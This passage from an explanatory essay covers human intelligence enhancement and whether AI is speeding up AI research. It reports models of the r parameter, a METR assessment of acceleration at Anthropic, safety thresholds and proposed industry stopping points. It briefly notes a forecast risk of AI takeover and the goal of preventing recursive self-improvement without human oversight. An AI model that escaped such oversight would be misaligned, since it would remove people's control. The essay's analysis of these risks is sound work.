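Each learning trial taught people a subject and then tested them on it. The people on the lists wanted to raise ability across many subjects at once, which changing the brain might do.

Embryo selection is the closest to use. Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA and add up the effects of thousands of small genetic differences linked with test scores. By 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering parents intelligence predictions of this kind. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted score would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average over choosing at random. Better predictors would increase this, and companies have advertised larger gains. These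 figures are all forecasts from genetic data, because the children are still too young for anyone to check the results in adulthood.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. If the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 2 IQ points, the best of five should beat the average by 2.3 points, the best of ten by 3.1 and the best of a hundred by 5.0. The method is also slow, since parents who chose an embryo in 2027 would not have a 25-year-old until about 2053.

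Brain implants have advanced quickly, but as medical treatment. In January 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its device in a paralysed man, who learned to move a computer cursor by thinking. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, turned a man's attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute with 97.5% of the words right, restoring much of what he had lost to disease. This rate is several times slower than ordinary speech, and a healthy person would do better with a keyboard. It amounts to only a few bits of information a second, well short of the 100 that Vinge hoped for in 1993.

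Among brain implants, those for memory have come closest to raising mental ability. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) recorded signals from the memory centres of a small group of epilepsy patients, then stimulated the same places with patterns based on those signals. The patients' recall improved by about a third. They already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories, so the result is weak evidence about what surgery could do for a healthy researcher.

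Yudkowsky now sees human enhancement as a way to survive AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and suggest using the time to make people smarter, so that someone might eventually learn to build AI safely. Yudkowsky's old objection to genetic enhancement was that AI would arrive before it could help. A halt would answer that objection only if it lasted long enough, which for embryo selection would mean decades. As with Leitl's plan of 2002, every capable team would have to wait.

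The small size of the gain is an even bigger obstacle. About 32 people in a million have an IQ above 160 on the usual scale. If embryo selection raised the IQs of a million children by 2.5 points each, about 63 of them would be above 160 instead of 32. By the same arithmetic, the world already has around 250,000 such people, so it would be far quicker to persuade a few dozen of them to work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares need people better at it than anyone alive, which would take much stronger methods, such as safely changing many genes at once or implanting a device that improves reasoning. Nobody has done either, and Algernon's Law gives some reason to expect hidden drawbacks.

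Smarter people could also build AI in secret or find ways to build it with fewer chips, which would make a halt harder to enforce. The reply is that the danger won't shrink on its own during a halt, so people need a way to use the time, and more researchers of ordinary brilliance may not be enough. That is a reason to study enhancement, but not to rely on it. An embryo also can't give informed consent, which Yudkowsky's own guide from the 1990s required.

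## 2025 to 2026: measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Enhancing people is slow, but by 2025 AI models were doing part of the work of building their successors. When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement in 1998 and 2008, no machine was doing AI research, so they had to argue from evidence about IQ scores, computer chips and chimpanzees. Researchers could now try to measure how much AI sped up this research, and whether each gain made the next come sooner.

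### One number for the old dispute

Hanson had argued that design tasks get harder as designers get better, and Yudkowsky had argued that better designers find improvements the old ones could not have thought of. Eth and Davidson compared the two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They used a single number, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

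Software efficiency is how much AI you get from a given amount of computing. If a new training method reaches the old score with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. Cumulative effort is all the research done on the problem so far. Suppose cumulative effort grows from 100 to 800 researcher-years, while software becomes 16 times as efficient. Effort has doubled three times and efficiency four times, so *r* is 4/3, or about 1.33.

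As long as people do the research, even a high *r* doesn't make progress accelerate. If companies hire fast enough to double cumulative effort every two years, efficiency doubles *r* times every two years and the pace stays steady. But if AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then comes sooner, as Yudkowsky's doublings did, only if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

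When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. The table assumes that the number of chips stays the same and that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings, in months | Tenth doubling |
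|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | 16 days |

So progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. (In the growth law of the earlier models, *p* is 2 − 1/*r*, so the two dividing lines are the same.)

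### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from fields where people have recorded both the efficiency of the software and the effort that went into it. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, got roughly 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Eth and Davidson relied heavily on that work. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress from better software alone with no extra chips, was plausible.

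In that follow-up paper, also from 2025, Davidson and Houlden used 1.2 as their central guess for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about three-fifths as long at the top. Their model also depends on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over all the research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

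These percentages depend on estimates of *r* that aren't very good. Counting researchers or papers is a crude way to measure effort, and chess programs and image recognition may not behave like language models. Measuring only efficiency also ignores that better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, which would make the feedback stronger than the count of doublings suggests.

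### Experiments need chips

The usual objection is that AI research takes experiments as well as thinking. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. In a common economic model, the pace of research is the square root of the product of labour and computing, so a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up the work by only 1.41 times. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With Davidson and Houlden's central guess of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before.

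In a stricter model, thinking and experiments alternate, so if experiments take up half the time in every project, even unlimited thinking can only double the pace.

Davidson replied that researchers can get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and catching mistakes before a run starts. More efficient software also helps, because a method that trains the same test model with half the computing lets the chips run twice as many tests. In the square-root model, this moves the dividing line back to an *r* of 1. The reply works well for small experiments but less well for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale, since a company's largest training run tends to use most of the chips it can get, however efficient its software is.

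Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour could largely replace computing, but it could not when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data are therefore consistent with both views, and which one is right depends on how many of the important experiments have to be large.

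### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders could see how good each new model was but not how the companies had made it. In August 2026 METR, which had earlier timed programmers with and without AI, sent a team into Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and a colleague without that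 conflict checked their work.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this was because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

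Unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress was unchanged except for a single jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models make that hard to believe.

### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

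Readers can't check the 80% for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That evidence included estimates of how fast the algorithms were improving and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor, but the public now has to take METR's word for the more important half of the finding.

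Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests another cause for at least some of the faster progress. On three of its four measures, AI had improved faster than the trend since 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented the method, so this explanation doesn't require AI to have sped up AI research. Reasoning models probably can't explain all of METR's result, though, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, eight months before METR's slower baseline period ended.

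If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. To double the total while computing grows as before, better methods have to supply three times as much progress as they did. Cotra's own figure for this step is two to three times. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour, so in the square-root model the labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour every month. Taking this into account, Cotra's final estimate is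 about ten times.

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, some staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. Cotra found the match surprisingly good. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and the programmers in its own early-2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. Cotra's figure of ten also depends on the square-root model. If labour can replace computing more easily than the model assumes, a smaller speedup would be enough.

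All of this concerns tasks with clear right answers, and the tests are becoming less useful. Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks in its index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported much the same problem with public models two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, finding that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

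### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. It also meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

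In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than twofold. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the twofold line, although most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no measurement of this kind could have shown whether the true factor was above or below 2.

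The company changed its position in the papers it has to file before selling shares to the public. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the later one was about where the research is heading.

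Acting on expectation makes sense for a safety rule because benchmark scores arrive only after researchers have trained and tested a model. By the time the scores show a doubling, the research that caused it is months old. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is much weaker evidence than a measurement that the doubling has happened. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's own forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of the redactions.

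### Why a faster year is not yet a loop

A doubled pace of research would be consistent with either the early stage of an intelligence explosion or a one-time gain from a very good tool, like the gain a laboratory gets from replacing hand calculations with a computer. To tell which it is, you have to know whether the pace keeps rising.

Suppose a company's software doubled in efficiency every 12 months until AI took over the research and immediately made it twice as fast, with the number of chips unchanged. If *r* is 1.2, the next five doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.8, they take 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 and 12 months, so the fifth takes as long as doublings did before AI took over. Over the first year, however, progress would average 2.1 times the old pace in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. Both figures are well within METR's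 range, so a single year of data can't show whether progress will keep accelerating or slow down.

Real companies also keep buying chips and hiring people, so each new model depends partly on investors' money as well as on the model before it. The clearest test would be to hold chips and staff constant for a few years and see whether progress still sped up, but no company competing with others would agree to that. An easier test is to wait. If the pace goes from two to four times the old rate while computing grows as before, the increase would be much harder to explain without strong feedback.

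METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. People still set the direction and judge the results, so the feedback loop runs partly at human speed, as it did for Engelbart's group.

However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If experiments were already holding everything back, someone in those interviews would presumably have complained about it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to investigate them.

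The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result shows that careful outsiders had been guessing too low, but not that *r* is above 1.

### From next year to 2050

Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this extrapolation "naive". Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. In that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

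Several people who had predicted later dates had also shortened their timelines. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who had once predicted a slow takeoff, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His statement was about danger rather than the date of superintelligence, but AI would have to become extremely capable in that time for the risk to be high.

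Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is evidence of ability, but mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea about training may take weeks on thousands of chips.

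Ege Erdil, who has studied the returns to research, expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

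The forecasts of next year and 2050 differ partly because they predict different things. The panel's milestone requires AI to surpass people in every profession, and AI could be better than anyone at designing AI without meeting it. The panel also answered half a year before METR's assessment and most of the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind. But Erdil had seen all of that and still said 2040, so new information doesn't explain the whole gap. The rest comes largely from the old disagreement about whether gains in one narrow kind of work quickly lead to gains everywhere else.

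### Agreeing on where to stop

Anthropic's policy lists its own plans and more demanding measures for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following unilaterally". On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that the leading developers agree together on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next stage. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which had materially hurt its competitive position.

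A limit has to be defined on some scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity on 22 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the argument at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, and a lower value means better prediction. If the model gives the right fragments probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its loss is the average of −log pᵢ, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss.

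OpenAI has measured this for years on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small change for such a difference in ability, so a limit on the loss would have to be precise to the second decimal place to be of any use.

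Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, offered to work on shared measures and wrote that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw serious problems with basing a limit on loss. Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at one company can't be compared with 0.8 at another.

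Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index. Companies that had to stop improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be the more dangerous path. Agents could also rewrite the program around a model without changing its loss, so part of the loop that the limit is meant to control could continue.

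Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, which would roughly cancel the acceleration that METR measured. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

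On 7 December, Pachocki was still pressing for an agreement, telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". Neither OpenAI essay says who would check that a company had stopped. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, much as METR had worked inside Anthropic. The evaluators could compare a company's reported score with its internal records, but a company with the redaction rights Anthropic had could still withhold most of their findings from everyone else.
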